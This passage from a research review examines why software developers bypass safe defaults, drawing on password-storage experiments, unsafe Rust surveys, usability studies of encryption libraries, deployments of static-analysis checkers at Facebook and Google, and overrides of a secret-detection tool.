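The researchers later enlarged the experiment to 40 students, keeping 18 of the first 20. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) reports that 12 of the 20 students they asked for security used at least a hash function, compared with none of the 20 they did not ask. Ten of the students they did not ask had Spring's ready-made function, but none used it in their finished programs.

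Eight of the 20 did not know that hashing and salting were important. Two wrongly thought the passwords were already secure, and two had tried to secure them but given up. Three prioritized getting the code to work, two said that security was not part of the task, and three knew it was needed but gave no reason for leaving it out. These reasons are self-reported, and some students may have been protecting their pride. But in an earlier pilot, some participants went back and secured their code after reading questions about password security in the closing survey, so they evidently had the skill and needed only a reminder.

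Spring appeared to help students who had decided to store passwords securely. All of those who used it scored 6 out of 7 for security, while those who used JSF scored between 2 and 6. (Nobody scored 7, which required a newer kind of hash function.) After correction for the number of tests the researchers ran, this difference could be due to chance. *Why Johnny Can't Store Passwords Securely?* (Wijayarathna and Arachchilage, 2018) describes a study of a more demanding interface, in which ten programmers used a Bouncycastle function that takes six inputs, with names such as `N`, `r` and `p` in its source code. Seven found the inputs hard to understand. Most participants gave every user the same salt, and one created two accounts with the same password, saw identical hashes and did not recognize the problem. The participants had been asked for security and shown which function to use, so their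 mistakes are better explained by the interface and gaps in their knowledge than by a lack of interest.

Of the 28 students who did not store passwords securely, 15 said they would have done so for a real employer. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this claim on professional freelancers. They posed as a start-up with a website for sharing sports photos and hired 43 people through Freelancer.com to complete its registration page. In *Replication*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew it was a study.

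| Participants | Secure when asked | Secure when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers who thought the job was real | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study | 15 of 22 | 5 of 21 |

(The middle row covers only first submissions and excludes one freelancer who suspected a study.) Most of the freelancers who weren't asked for security behaved as the students had, even though they expected real people to use their code. Danilova and colleagues concluded that deceiving participants had made no large difference for this task. The students' results are therefore hard to dismiss as laboratory behaviour.

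Many of these solutions were secure only in a loose sense, because any hash function counted, including long-outdated ones. Of the 21 freelancers who had been asked for security and believed the job was real, only 5 scored 6 out of 7 with their first submission. Eight of the 21 submitted something insecure, but five of those eight had tried to protect the passwords with either ordinary encryption, which anyone with the key can reverse, or Base64, a text encoding that anyone can reverse without a key.

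The researchers also wrote to 18 freelancers whose code stored passwords in plain text and asked them to store the passwords securely. Twelve switched to a hash function, three to ordinary encryption and three to Base64, which one of them described as "very tough to decrypt". *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) similarly reports that developers who stored passwords insecurely thought they were following best practice.

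Paying developers more had no clear effect. At €200, 11 of 22 first submissions were secure, compared with 6 of 20 at €100, a gap that could be due to chance in groups this small. This was also a weak test of the economic explanation, because the extra €100 did not depend on whether the passwords were secure. A bonus for secure storage or a penalty for a breach would have been a better test.

The recruitment figures are more informative about effort. When the job description asked for secure storage, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted the €100 offer and 14 of 20 accepted the €200 offer. When it didn't mention security, 12 of 18 accepted €100 and 11 of 14 accepted €200. Freelancers seem to have regarded security as extra work that should cost more. When the researchers asked some freelancers to fix plain-text storage, one requested another €20.

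Asking for security takes little effort, and it had a large effect in all three groups. This fits Wurster and van Oorschot's view that developers concentrate on what others will judge them on. But a developer who had never thought about stored passwords also learns from the request that they need protecting, so the experiments cannot separate a lack of awareness from low priority.

### Protection that developers have to remember

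Finifter and Wagner's *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* examined larger programs written by professionals. In a 2007 contest organized by a researcher named Prechelt, nine teams of three programmers had 30 hours to build the same website, where members take a personality test and look for people they might like to meet. Three teams used Java, three Perl and three PHP. The instructions did not mention security. Finifter and Wagner found 91 vulnerabilities by reviewing the code by hand and attacking the sites with an automated tool.

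They then recorded how much protection each team's frameworks had offered against each kind of fault. Some protection was always on, some was on unless the developer opted out, and some was off until the developer opted in. The weakest kind was manual, where the developer had to call a protective function every time. In cross-site scripting, for example, a site displays a visitor's text in a way that makes other visitors' browsers run it as code. With a manual filter, one forgotten call is enough to make the site vulnerable.

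Developers often forgot to call a protection that was available to them. For 37 of the 91 vulnerabilities, a framework the team was already using offered a manual protection that would have prevented the fault. For 30 of the 91, the team had used the protection correctly elsewhere in the same program. These developers knew how to use the safeguard and had not rejected it, but they missed a place. More training or clearer documentation would probably have helped them little, but a framework that filtered all text automatically would have covered the places they missed.

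Only two vulnerabilities occurred where a team's own framework offered automatic protection. The contrast between 37 and 2 means less than it seems to, because hardly any of the frameworks protected automatically against the most common faults, so teams had few opportunities to ignore such protection. One Perl team, which had no protection against cross-site scripting at all, also accounted for 33 of the 91 vulnerabilities.

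Opt-in protection worked better for session management, which lets a site recognize a logged-in visitor from page to page, than for password storage. All seven teams whose frameworks supported secure sessions got them right, including three that had to opt in, and both teams without support got them wrong. Four teams had frameworks with opt-in support for secure password storage, and all four stored passwords insecurely. A likely reason is that a site with logins doesn't work without sessions, so the developers had to find their framework's session functions, whereas a login page works just as well with plain-text passwords. The ten students who used Spring and weren't asked to store passwords securely were in the same position. An opt-in safeguard may therefore work well when developers need it to finish the feature and poorly when nothing visible depends on it.

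Finifter and Wagner also count cross-site request forgery as a success for automatic protection. In this attack, a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site where the visitor is logged in. Only two programs resisted it, and they were the only two whose frameworks offered any protection. One of those frameworks required developers to apply the protection manually, so the result shows that some support is better than none, but it doesn't show that automatic support is better than manual. The nine programs had only four SQL injection vulnerabilities, all in two of the programs, which is too few to compare frameworks.

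The teams chose their own languages and frameworks, so more careful developers may have picked better-protected ones. Finifter and Wagner ran 19 statistical tests, three of which were significant, and they call even their strongest results only suggestive. But differences between teams can't explain the repeated lapses by teams that had used a filter correctly elsewhere, and the evidence for those lapses doesn't depend on the tests.

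### A tool that writes the code

CogniCrypt, which Wickert and colleagues used to scan Java projects, can also generate encryption code. It is a plugin for Eclipse, a program for editing and running code. A developer picks a task, such as encrypting a file, and answers a few questions that need little knowledge of cryptography. The plugin then adds working code to her project and checks for misuse whenever she saves a file.

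In *Securing Your Crypto-API Usage Through Tool Support*, Krüger, Reif and colleagues recruited 32 students to encrypt a file with a password and send a message over a TLS connection. Each student did one task with CogniCrypt and the other with Eclipse alone. The researchers varied the order and pairing of tasks and tools, and asked everyone to pay attention to security. They analysed the results of 24 students.

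With CogniCrypt, 12 of 13 students got the file encryption to run, compared with 6 of 11 without it. For the TLS connection, 10 of 11 succeeded with CogniCrypt and 2 of 13 without it. Among the file-encryption programs that ran, 8 of the 12 written with CogniCrypt had a perfect security score, compared with 1 of the 6 written without it. Unlike Keyczar, the plugin improved security and made the job easier to finish, so developers had a selfish reason to use it.

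Even so, some students bypassed it. Many first tried to do the task by hand and turned to the generator only when they got stuck. One generated the right code, ignored it and wrote a replacement that crashed. Another deleted the example showing how to call the generated code, then wrote an insecure version that did not fully work. Several students couldn't tell which code was new or how to connect it to their own. Two complained of confusing warnings, which came from a known fault in the checker.

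### Developers who went around the tools

The other eight students whom Krüger and colleagues recruited never ran CogniCrypt, although the instructor had asked participants to use its features as much as possible. The researchers, who excluded these students, had not expected this and had prepared no questions about it, so nobody knows why a quarter of the students bypassed the tool. Acar and colleagues likewise excluded 26 of the 282 people who had completed the survey with valid answers, because those 26 had not used their assigned library. Excluding such people makes sense for learning how well a tool works for those who use it, but it removes the most direct evidence of bypass from either experiment and makes the tools look more effective than they would be if a company simply installed them.

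The volunteers in Acar and colleagues' experiment were probably more motivated than most developers, since they were unpaid and more active on GitHub than the people who declined. Developers in general may therefore write secure code less often than these volunteers did. The comparison between libraries is less affected, because the same kind of person volunteered for all of them. Only 18 of the 256 participants had used their assigned library before, so the experiment mostly measured first encounters, when poor documentation does the most harm. A team that had used Keyczar for a year would already know how to create keys.

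Participants in the encryption experiments did short exercises, filling in prepared fragments of code. Naiakshina and colleagues argue that small, focused encryption tasks miss most of the problems they saw, because developers given such a task already know what to think about. Their own participants had more to do and could overlook security, but they still worked on small projects with no real users. A developer who replaces an outdated hash on a live website has to keep thousands of existing accounts working and may need a colleague's approval. None of the experiments included this kind of work, so they probably understate the effort of adopting a safe option in older software.

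The experiments support the interface explanation most strongly, since developers made fewer security errors with simple libraries than with complex ones. Support for safe defaults is more indirect. Developers often left opt-in protection unused, but no experiment gave them a safe default and measured how many switched it off. The experiments barely tested deliberate refusal, because few participants had a reason to refuse. Taking an extra day could not lose participants a customer, and the safe option rarely blocked something they needed.

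The closest thing to a test of time pressure happened by accident. In a pilot for the password experiments, Naiakshina and colleagues told seven students to expect four to five hours of work. Some took longer, grew frustrated and gave up, leaving insecure or broken code. In interviews, the students said time was a major factor. The researchers discarded the results and advertised the next round as lasting eight hours.

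## What developers say about their reasons

Developers who use unsafe Rust are good people to ask why they bypass a safe default, because they have to type `unsafe` to do it. Most say they knew of no safe way to do the job, and about half say the unsafe way was faster. Developers who use encryption libraries, by contrast, generally say they wanted the safe result but struggled to get it from the library.

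### Reasons for using unsafe Rust

McCormack, Dougan and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust*, interviewed 19 developers who regularly wrote unsafe code, then surveyed 160 who had at least worked with it. Survey respondents could give more than one reason for using unsafe code. Of those who answered, 77% said they weren't aware of a safe alternative, 47% said they could have used a safe pattern but unsafe code was faster or took less memory, and only 18% said they could have used a safe pattern but found unsafe code easier.

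About a third gave both of the first two reasons. (The paper's table labels 92% as the share who gave both, but since only 77% gave the first, this must be the share who gave at least one.)

Developers often used `unsafe` to call older code in another language. Rust's compiler can't check a function written in C, so calling one normally requires `unsafe`. In the survey, 70% of respondents called functions in other languages, most often C. *I wouldn't want my unsafe code to run my pacemaker* (Höltervennhoff, Klostermeyer and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 26 developers, all but one of whom had used unsafe code for this purpose. Qin and colleagues, cited by McCormack and colleagues, inspected unsafe operations in Rust's standard library and ten popular packages and found that 42% were there to work with other code and 22% to improve speed.

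Other developers needed something that Rust's rules can't express. Those who worked on operating systems or on just-in-time compilers, which generate machine code while a program runs, found it hard to avoid using raw memory addresses. One developer had to make the program jump to an address that they had no way to verify. Another's program had only one thread, but an existing interface required the developer to declare a type safe to share between threads. Rust accepts that declaration only as unsafe code.

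### Whether a safe alternative existed

The survey's most popular answer was "I am not aware of a safe alternative", which could mean that the developer had established that none existed or had never looked. McCormack and colleagues therefore asked the 123 people who chose it how often they were certain that a safe version would be completely impossible. 65% were certain at least most of the time, but only 14% were always certain, and 17% were certain only sometimes or never. So about half of all respondents both gave this reason and were usually sure of it. One interviewee admitted that "there's probably a better way that I just don't know about yet".

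Zhang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Dual Nature of Necessity in Use of Rust Unsafe Code*, read 5,946 unsafe blocks from 140 popular libraries and applications and found hundreds that had safe alternatives. These were a minority, which suggests that developers are right more often than not when they think unsafe code is necessary. The researchers also built a plugin that suggests safe replacements for nine common patterns. When they tried it on 140 unsafe blocks with known bugs, it offered a safe version that removed the bug in 28.6% of cases.

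Their test, however, counted unsafe code as unnecessary if any safe version existed, even a slower one, as McCormack and colleagues point out. For instance, Rust's safe container `RefCell` checks while the program runs that no part of it is changing a value another part is reading. A developer who avoids `RefCell` because those checks take time may have a sound reason, but her unsafe code would still count as unnecessary.

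Developers may also truthfully say they had no safe alternative when a project's maintainers could have built one but didn't. *Tock* (2026), a retrospective on an operating system written in Rust, describes contributors who often used unsafe code in new ways to support unusual hardware features, then built more code on top of it. The maintainers write that they should have provided more safe abstractions to guide contributors. They have kept the amount of unsafe code low and steady, but only through continuous work.

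Experience also affects how much unsafe code developers write. One developer whom Höltervennhoff and colleagues interviewed said that a project had less unsafe code than when it began, even though it had gained features, because a colleague had "slowly learned to trust that there is usually a safe way". The colleague presumably thought the earlier unsafe code was necessary when he wrote it.

### Speed that developers often did not measure

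Some unsafe functions do the same job as a safe one but leave out a check. One of the developers whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed received text from a Python program and skipped the check that it was valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. The choice looks roughly like this:

```rust
let name = std::str::from_utf8(bytes)?;                      // checks the encoding
let name = unsafe { std::str::from_utf8_unchecked(bytes) };  // skips the check
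```

The developer was confident that Python would only send valid text. If Python sends invalid text, the first line returns an error. The second line lets the invalid text into a program whose other code assumes all text is valid, which can cause memory errors later.

Of the 76 respondents who used unsafe code for speed, 46% measured the difference at least most of the time, and 36% did so only sometimes or never. The 46% may overstate how many took real measurements, because the question didn't distinguish between timing the program and judging by eye. One interviewee admitted to optimizing code prematurely on a hunch that it would run often. Another carefully timed three versions of a component. The version with the most unsafe code was the fastest, but the developer chose one with a moderate amount as a compromise between speed and safety.

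The developers in the other interview study were more sceptical that speed justified unsafe code. Seven of the 26 told Höltervennhoff and colleagues that they wouldn't use it to make a program faster, while six would consider it if the gain was noticeable. Nine were satisfied with the compiler's optimization, which sometimes made safe code as fast as unsafe code or faster. One developer still left out the checks that stop a program from reading past the end of an array, but conceded that the checks "probably would not hurt that much".

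Some programs need to be fast. One interviewee wrote a library for converting data into a form that programs can store or send, and one of its goals was to be extremely fast. But a developer who hasn't measured the speedup is taking a risk without knowing what she gains. Timing both versions is easy and may show that the safe one is fast enough.

### Why an earlier survey put speed first

Evans and colleagues, who counted unsafe code in Rust packages, also surveyed 20 developers on Reddit's Rust forum. In that survey, speed came first.

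| Reason | McCormack and colleagues, survey | Evans and colleagues, survey | Höltervennhoff and colleagues, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 77% knew of no safe alternative | 40% found safe Rust too restrictive; 10% needed `unsafe` to make the code compile | 18 of 26 tried to avoid unsafe code or used it only if really necessary |
| Speed | 47% | 55% | 6 of 26 would consider it; 7 would not |
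| Ease | 18% | 25% found the safe version too verbose or complicated; 5% found unsafe code faster to write | Some mentioned saving effort |

The two surveys had similar results for speed, since the gap between 47% and 55% amounts to fewer than two people in a survey of 20. The results for necessity differ much more, and much of that difference probably comes from the wording. McCormack and colleagues offered one broad answer for every case in which a developer knew of no safe alternative. Evans and colleagues split such cases between "too restrictive" and "needed to make the code compile", and some respondents wrote in other reasons, such as working with C or with specialized hardware. In answer to another question, 45% of the 20 said they used `unsafe` to call C functions, so many of them may have had no safe alternative either.

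The interview counts aren't comparable to those percentages, because a participant who didn't mention speed may still have used unsafe code for it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues warn against treating their counts as measurements. They also recruited differently, mostly by emailing people who had contributed unsafe code to well-known open-source projects. These contributors may be more careful than the average Rust user, or at least more used to defending their choices in public.

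Enthusiasts probably dominate all three samples. Of McCormack and colleagues' 160 respondents, 83 had heard about the survey on Reddit and 52 through a Rust newsletter. Respondents averaged more than 14 years' experience in software, and two-thirds had contributed to a published package. The researchers describe their results as a best case. People who choose to answer questions about unsafe code are likely to work on the low-level programs that need it, which would raise the figure for necessity. Beginners who add `unsafe` to silence compiler errors are less likely to read the newsletter, or to admit in a survey that they do this.

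### Preferring safe code and leaving unsafe code in place

Most respondents (82%) said that when a safe interface exists, they choose it over an unsafe one always or most of the time. But 88% said they only sometimes or never rewrite programs to remove unsafe code, as did 85% of those who regularly wrote unsafe code.

Both answers can be true. When a developer first writes the code, the safe interface may take no more work than the unsafe one. Replacing unsafe code that already works takes time, could introduce a new fault and adds nothing users will notice. A developer who thinks no safe version is possible also has no reason to try. Some respondents may have had little unsafe code to remove, but the question gave them no way to say so.

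The difference still matters to library designers because if a new release adds a safe function where none existed, most developers may well use it in new code but leave their old unsafe calls in place. Code review is one chance to catch those calls. Eight of the developers Höltervennhoff and colleagues interviewed said that when they reviewed unsafe code, they suggested a safe rewrite or wrote one themselves where possible.

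The preference for safe interfaces seems to be partly social. One library author told McCormack and colleagues that "everyone wants a safe interface", and another expected users to blame the library even when they had broken its stated rules. Under the economic explanation, a library author bears part of the loss through damage to her reputation. The same social pressure makes the 82% figure harder to trust, because respondents knew which answer the Rust community would approve of.

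In the survey, 43% of respondents had also published unsafe functions for other developers to call. Of these, 76% said they could not make the function safe without relying on the caller to meet some condition. Half cited speed. One interviewee published unsafe functions so that users could bypass the library's safe ones if those proved difficult to use.

One developer used a Rust wrapper around a C font library that treated the fonts as short-lived, although they would stay in memory as long as the program ran. Rather than rearrange the program, the developer used unsafe code to declare that the fonts would last, and described this as "working around a bad API". As with the PHP developers who stripped out automatic escaping, the safe interface imposed a restriction that the job didn't need, and bypassing it was easier than complying.

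### Encryption interfaces that were too low-level

In *Jumping Through Hoops* (2016), Nadi, Krüger and colleagues combined four small studies of Java's encryption functions. They read the 100 most-viewed Stack Overflow questions about these functions and the code of 100 GitHub projects. They also surveyed 11 developers who had asked such questions and 37 others who used Java encryption libraries.

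Seven of the 100 questions were not about encryption. Of the other 93, 53 came from people who seemed to know which method they wanted but not how to make the library carry it out. One developer called a function that encrypts part of the data and ignored the encrypted bytes it returned, so decryption failed. Another 20 questions came from people who lacked some knowledge of cryptography, including six who also had trouble with the interface. The rest were about setting up the library or finding a suitable one.

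Of the 100 projects, 64 did something ordinary, encrypting data with a single shared key. Yet 24 of the 37 surveyed developers (65%) found their usual library hard to use, including nine who rated themselves very knowledgeable about cryptography. Of the 21 who explained why, ten said the interface wasn't high-level enough and nine complained of poor documentation. One wrote that most developers need "simple high-level abstractions, not the complete toolbox".

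This missing feature differs in kind from those in Rust. Java can encrypt a file, but developers have to assemble the operation from a cipher, a mode, a key and other parts, and can get any of them wrong. Nine of the 27 developers who suggested improvements wanted functions designed around whole tasks, such as storing data securely. This fits the experimental finding that people wrote more secure code when a library made more of the choices for them.

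Developers were less open about gaps in their knowledge. None of the 37 said they frequently had trouble working out which cryptographic concept they needed, and 43% said they never did. But in three of the forum questions, the developer confused encryption with hashing, and some of the GitHub projects encrypted passwords when they should have hashed them. The exact split between interface problems and knowledge problems is uncertain because the two researchers who classified the forum questions agreed only moderately on what was holding each person back.

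### Trouble before the encryption starts

Patnaik and colleagues compared forum questions about seven encryption libraries with Green and Smith's principles and published a count for each of the 16 issues they identified. The totals across the libraries show that little of the trouble was about cryptography itself.

| What the developer was struggling with | Questions | Share of relevant questions |
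|---|---|---|
| Building the library or making it work with other software | 721 | 31% |
| Missing or unclear documentation, or a lack of examples | 556 | 24% |
| Deciding which function to use, or understanding how it works | 333 | 14% |
| Code that looked right but failed | 305 | 13% |
| A question that the library's documentation already answered | 195 | 8% |
| Basic knowledge of cryptography | 93 | 4% |

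Only 37 questions were requests for a feature that the library didn't support. Compatibility was a larger obstacle. One developer, for example, needed to encrypt data in C# on Windows and decrypt it on Linux with a different library. A developer in that position can't simply choose the best interface, because the two programs have to be compatible.

Green and Smith's ten principles cover build, compatibility and performance problems least well. Patnaik and colleagues could match build and compatibility problems to only a few of the principles, and slow performance to none. A developer could therefore give up on a library with safe defaults and clear function names because they can't install it.

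The totals mostly describe one library, since OpenSSL accounts for about 80% of the relevant questions. Some of those came from people who were converting certificates on the command line, not writing a program. The mix of problems also differs between libraries. Build problems made up 36% of questions about PyCrypto but 8% of those about Bouncy Castle, a Java library. A question shows where a developer got stuck, but the forum rarely shows whether they then solved the problem, switched to another library or gave up on encryption.

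### Copied examples

Developers seldom mention copying as a reason for unsafe code, and McCormack and colleagues didn't list it among the answers in their survey. Höltervennhoff and colleagues interviewed 26 developers, and only one said they had copied unsafe code from documentation. Most wrote it from scratch.

Developers working with encryption want example code. Patnaik and colleagues counted 145 questions from people looking for it, and most of those who complained to Nadi and colleagues about poor documentation mentioned a lack of useful examples. A developer who can't find an example in the official documentation will look elsewhere, like the participants who pasted an obsolete cipher from blog posts. She may never learn that the example was insecure, so she wouldn't give it as a reason if asked.

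AI assistants are now another source of examples. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) lists unclear documentation and complicated interfaces among the reasons developers use assistants, and warns that models trained on both secure and insecure code may reproduce the insecure patterns. Their suggestions also lack a blog post's date and any reader comments that might point out the mistake. Developers also face new libraries for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, and *When Security Meets Usability* (2026) found little or no research on how usable those interfaces are.

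### Developers who never noticed a choice

All the developers in these studies had already come across unsafe code or an encryption library. The interviews and surveys leave out developers who never learned that a safe option existed, so they probably make deliberate bypass look more common than it is among developers as a whole.

The same is largely true of developers who inherit unsafe code from packages they depend on. In the survey by McCormack and colleagues, 88% only sometimes or never checked how their dependencies used unsafe code. In the other interview study, eight of the 26 developers mostly added packages without checking them, some because they lacked time.

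Even a deliberate bypass can rest on a misunderstanding. Ten of those 26 believed that `unsafe` turns off some or all of the compiler's checks. It actually permits a few extra operations and leaves the usual checks running. Höltervennhoff and colleagues worry that developers with this misconception may also assume that tools for finding faults in unsafe code can't help them. One participant said there wasn't much that tools could do.

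Developers may also misremember their reasons. Someone who chose unsafe code because it was quicker may later remember it as the only way. The Rust researchers mostly asked about developers' usual habits and did not compare the answers with the developers' code. It would be more reliable to pick a particular unsafe block, ask the developer who wrote it why it is there, and have an expert look for a safe version. The password experiments came closer to this because the researchers had each student's finished program when they asked about it.

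## Warnings, linters and deprecation notices

Facebook's developers fixed more than 70% of the problems that an automated checker reported during code review, but almost none when they received its reports later as a list. In company records like these, developers tend to act on optional warnings about code they are still writing, but rarely change old code because of a notice. The warnings weren't randomly assigned, so most of the comparisons involve several differences at once.

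### Infer's two deployments at Facebook

The checker, Infer, is a static analysis tool, meaning it examines source code without running it. It looks for faults such as memory errors, sometimes by tracing a value through several functions. Linters are simpler static analysis tools that report suspect patterns, such as a call to an outdated function.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company first ran Infer once a night on all the code of its Android app. The Infer team read the results and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. Developers acted on almost none of the reports, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% were false alarms.

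Facebook then moved Infer into code review, where colleagues read a proposed change before it joins the shared code. Infer analyses each submitted change, typically within 15 to 20 minutes, and posts its findings as review comments. By default, it reports only problems the change introduces. The analysis and its rate of false alarms stayed the same, but the share of reported problems that developers fixed rose above 70%.

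Facebook's developers attributed the difference mainly to timing and relevance. A developer who receives a report about old code has to put her current work aside and remember how the old code worked. During review, she is already thinking about the code and expecting comments on it. With the nightly list, the Infer team also had to guess who should fix each problem, and the person who caused it might have changed teams or left the company. Review comments avoid this problem because they go to the person who just submitted the change.

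Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference, even with a sample of only 20 to 30 problems. If developers had been 70% likely to fix each of 20 problems, the probability that they would fix two or fewer is well under one in a million. But the two deployments also differed in other ways. Fixing old code means starting a new change and getting it reviewed, whereas a developer who gets the comment during review only has to edit a change that is already open. The reviewer can also see the comment, which makes it harder to ignore.

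Reporting problems during review doesn't guarantee a high fix rate. Infer's reports of concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, had a fix rate of about 50%. Reports made after review can also work if someone is assigned to read them. Facebook's security engineers use another tool, Zoncolan, to list possible vulnerabilities in the website's existing code. They check the alarms, then assign each problem to the responsible team with guidance on fixing it. In one six-month period, this process dealt with 122 severe problems, while Zoncolan's checks on new changes dealt with 211.

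### Google's limits on unhelpful reports

Google had already tried and failed to get developers to use FindBugs, a static analysis tool for Java, by putting its reports into code review. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes this and two earlier attempts. The first, in 2006, was a dashboard of problems that few developers visited. Next, a small team filed bug reports about the most important problems. During a special week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but only 16% of the reviewed warnings were fixed.

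In its third attempt, Google posted FindBugs warnings as code review comments. Developers lost confidence in the tool because too many comments were unhelpful. Each developer could also filter the comments, so two people working on the same code might see different warnings. Google dropped the system in 2011.

Its successor, Tricorder, sets a limit on unhelpful reports. Sadowski and colleagues call a report an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it, even if the report was correct. For a check that appears in code review, at most 10% of reports may be effective false positives. Each report has a "Not useful" button, and reviewers can click "Please fix" to ask the author for a correction. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks exceeds 10%, the Tricorder team switches the check off until somebody improves it.

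In January 2018, developers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day and "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day. That ratio of about 5% is well within the 10% limit, but it leaves out reports nobody clicked on, so the share of unhelpful reports may have been higher. Sadowski and colleagues say they chose 10% somewhat arbitrarily, though it seemed to satisfy developers.

Sometimes a clearer message was enough to make a check useful. One check flagged calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function, which accepted only `%s` as a placeholder. About once a week, a developer who had used a different placeholder complained that the check was wrong because the number of values matched the number of placeholders. The team added to the message that the function accepted only `%s`, and the complaints stopped.

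Google turned some checks into compile errors, which stop a program from building, after its compiler team found that developers ignored compiler warnings. The first such check for Java caught this mistake:

```java
checkNotNull("uid was null", uid);   // wrong order: always passes
checkNotNull(uid, "uid was null");   // checks uid
```

The function checks that its first argument has a value, and uses the second as the error message if it doesn't. In the first line, the developer has swapped them, so the function checks the error message, which always has a value.

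Before enabling a new compile error, the team responsible searched all of Google's code for the mistake, generated corrections and sent them to the code's owners for approval. It enabled the error only after fixing every existing case. Of the developers who received a correction and answered a survey, 57% were happy to have it, 41% were neutral and 2% were unhappy. The economic explanation would predict this result, because the people who wanted the check did most of the work.

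Google requires compile errors to be easy to understand and fix, to concern correctness rather than style, and never to appear on correct code. Many serious problems don't qualify, because a tool can't detect them reliably or because fixing them would require restructuring the program. Google reports those during code review. It also leaves style problems until review, since a developer who has temporarily disabled some code while debugging doesn't want an error about unused code.

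In a Google survey, developers considered 74% of the problems flagged at compile time to be real, compared with 21% of those found in code already checked in. Sadowski and colleagues attribute the difference to testing and review, which catch many of the important faults first. The problems in Infer's nightly list may likewise have been less important than those in its review comments, which would explain some of the gap in fix rates.

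### A block that developers could override

Passwords and access keys often end up in source code. In *Why secret detection tools are not enough*, Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues (2022) studied a tool for preventing this at XTech, their name for an American software company with more than a thousand developers. XTech keeps its code in Git, which stores earlier versions of every file. If a developer uploads a password and later deletes it, anyone with access to the code can still find it, so the company has to replace the password. The tool therefore scans each upload and blocks it if any of the text looks like a secret.

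A developer whose upload is blocked can remove the secret, leave out the file, abandon the work or override the tool. To override it once, she adds a special phrase to the message describing her change. To make the tool ignore the text permanently, she puts a marker in the file itself or in a separate settings file. Neither override requires a colleague's approval.

The researchers analysed a year of records from June 2019 to May 2020, covering 18 million uploads.

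| What the developer did | Warnings | Share | Average upload attempts after the first warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the secret | 37,000 | 26.2% | 6.6 |
| Left out the file or abandoned the work | 32,000 | 22.4% | 2.5 |
| Overrode the tool once | 63,000 | 44.2% | 2.6 |
| Overrode the tool permanently | 10,000 | 7.2% | 0.6 |

Developers overrode the tool in 51.4% of cases. Removing a secret usually took more attempts than overriding the tool, which suggests that many developers found removal difficult. One complained that the tool kept flagging a password after they had removed it, because it was still in the history of the change. A few extreme cases, some with about 400 attempts, inflate the averages.

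A fifth of the developers who received a warning accounted for 85% of the flagged text that was exposed. Some may have been careless, but others may have worked on projects that set off many false alarms. The researchers did not check whether each piece of flagged text was really a secret, so we can't tell these groups apart from the records.

The researchers sent a survey to 451 full-time developers who had used a one-time override in the previous seven days, with a link to the flagged text to help them remember. The final survey was anonymous because developers in the pilot had worried about being blamed. It received 113 replies.

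| Developer's account of the flagged text | Replies |
|---|---|
| Not a real secret | 50 (44%) |
| Already in the code before this change | 7 (6%) |
| A real secret, since removed | 16 (14%) |
| A real secret that they intended to remove | 9 (8%) |
| A real secret that they would not remove | 16 (14%) |
| Answer in their own words | 15 (13%) |

Rahman and colleagues combine the first two rows and conclude that half of the warnings were false positives. But a secret that was already in the code may still be real, so their figure measures whether developers thought the warning was wrong or irrelevant. Of the 15 overrides that developers explained in their own words, the researchers attributed 11 to the tool and 4 to the developer's circumstances or choices. With these included, there were 68 overrides (60%) that developers blamed on the tool and 45 (40%) that they did not.

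Many of the false alarms came from made-up passwords in tests, or from placeholders that the program would replace with real passwords at runtime. In four cases, the tool had flagged the name of a secret that the developer had stored safely elsewhere. These developers would not have needed to override a more accurate tool.

The 16 developers who planned to leave a real secret in place mostly considered it unimportant. Eight of their answers were that it wasn't used in a live product, and six were that it protected nothing of much value (each developer could give several reasons). They had more information about the secret's purpose than the tool had, but Rahman and colleagues warn that an attacker can use a minor password to reach more valuable systems. Developers may underestimate this risk even when they know what the password protects.

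The nine developers who intended to remove the secret later gave more practical reasons, and some gave more than one. Four didn't know which solution to use, three said that removing it immediately would endanger a deadline, three had tried but found it too difficult in the time available, and two said it would break another team's service. These numbers are tiny, but they show that developers can use the same override button because they lack knowledge, lack time or disagree with the rule.

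If the 113 were typical, about 25,000 of the year's 63,000 one-time overrides would have involved real secrets. This estimate is rough because three-quarters of the developers did not reply, and those who had knowingly uploaded a real password may have been less willing to answer even an anonymous survey. It also doesn't cover permanent overrides or show how many of the removals were responses to false alarms. XTech runs further scans after the upload and requires teams to replace exposed secrets within a set time, so it had other chances to catch the uploaded secrets.

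### Why an override differs from a warning and a ban

Suppose a developer accidentally uploads a settings file that contains a real database password. If the tool only prints a warning, the password is already in the shared history when she reads it. A block keeps the password out unless she decides to override it. A colleague uploading a test with a made-up password could ignore the warning or override the block, but a block with no override would stop his work.

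| Type of check | If the developer does nothing | If the check is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The unsafe code goes in | She ignores it |
| Block with an override | The unsafe code stays out | She overrides it |
| Ban | The unsafe code stays out | She is stuck until somebody changes the code or the rule |

A block with an override is a safe default with an escape hatch. It protects developers who make a mistake without noticing, and overriding it leaves a record that the company can check. Ignoring a warning usually leaves no such record. A ban would also prevent deliberate exceptions, but developers might find less visible ways around it. The colleague could split his made-up password into two pieces and join them when the test runs, which might hide it from the scanner. Another developer could hide a real password the same way.

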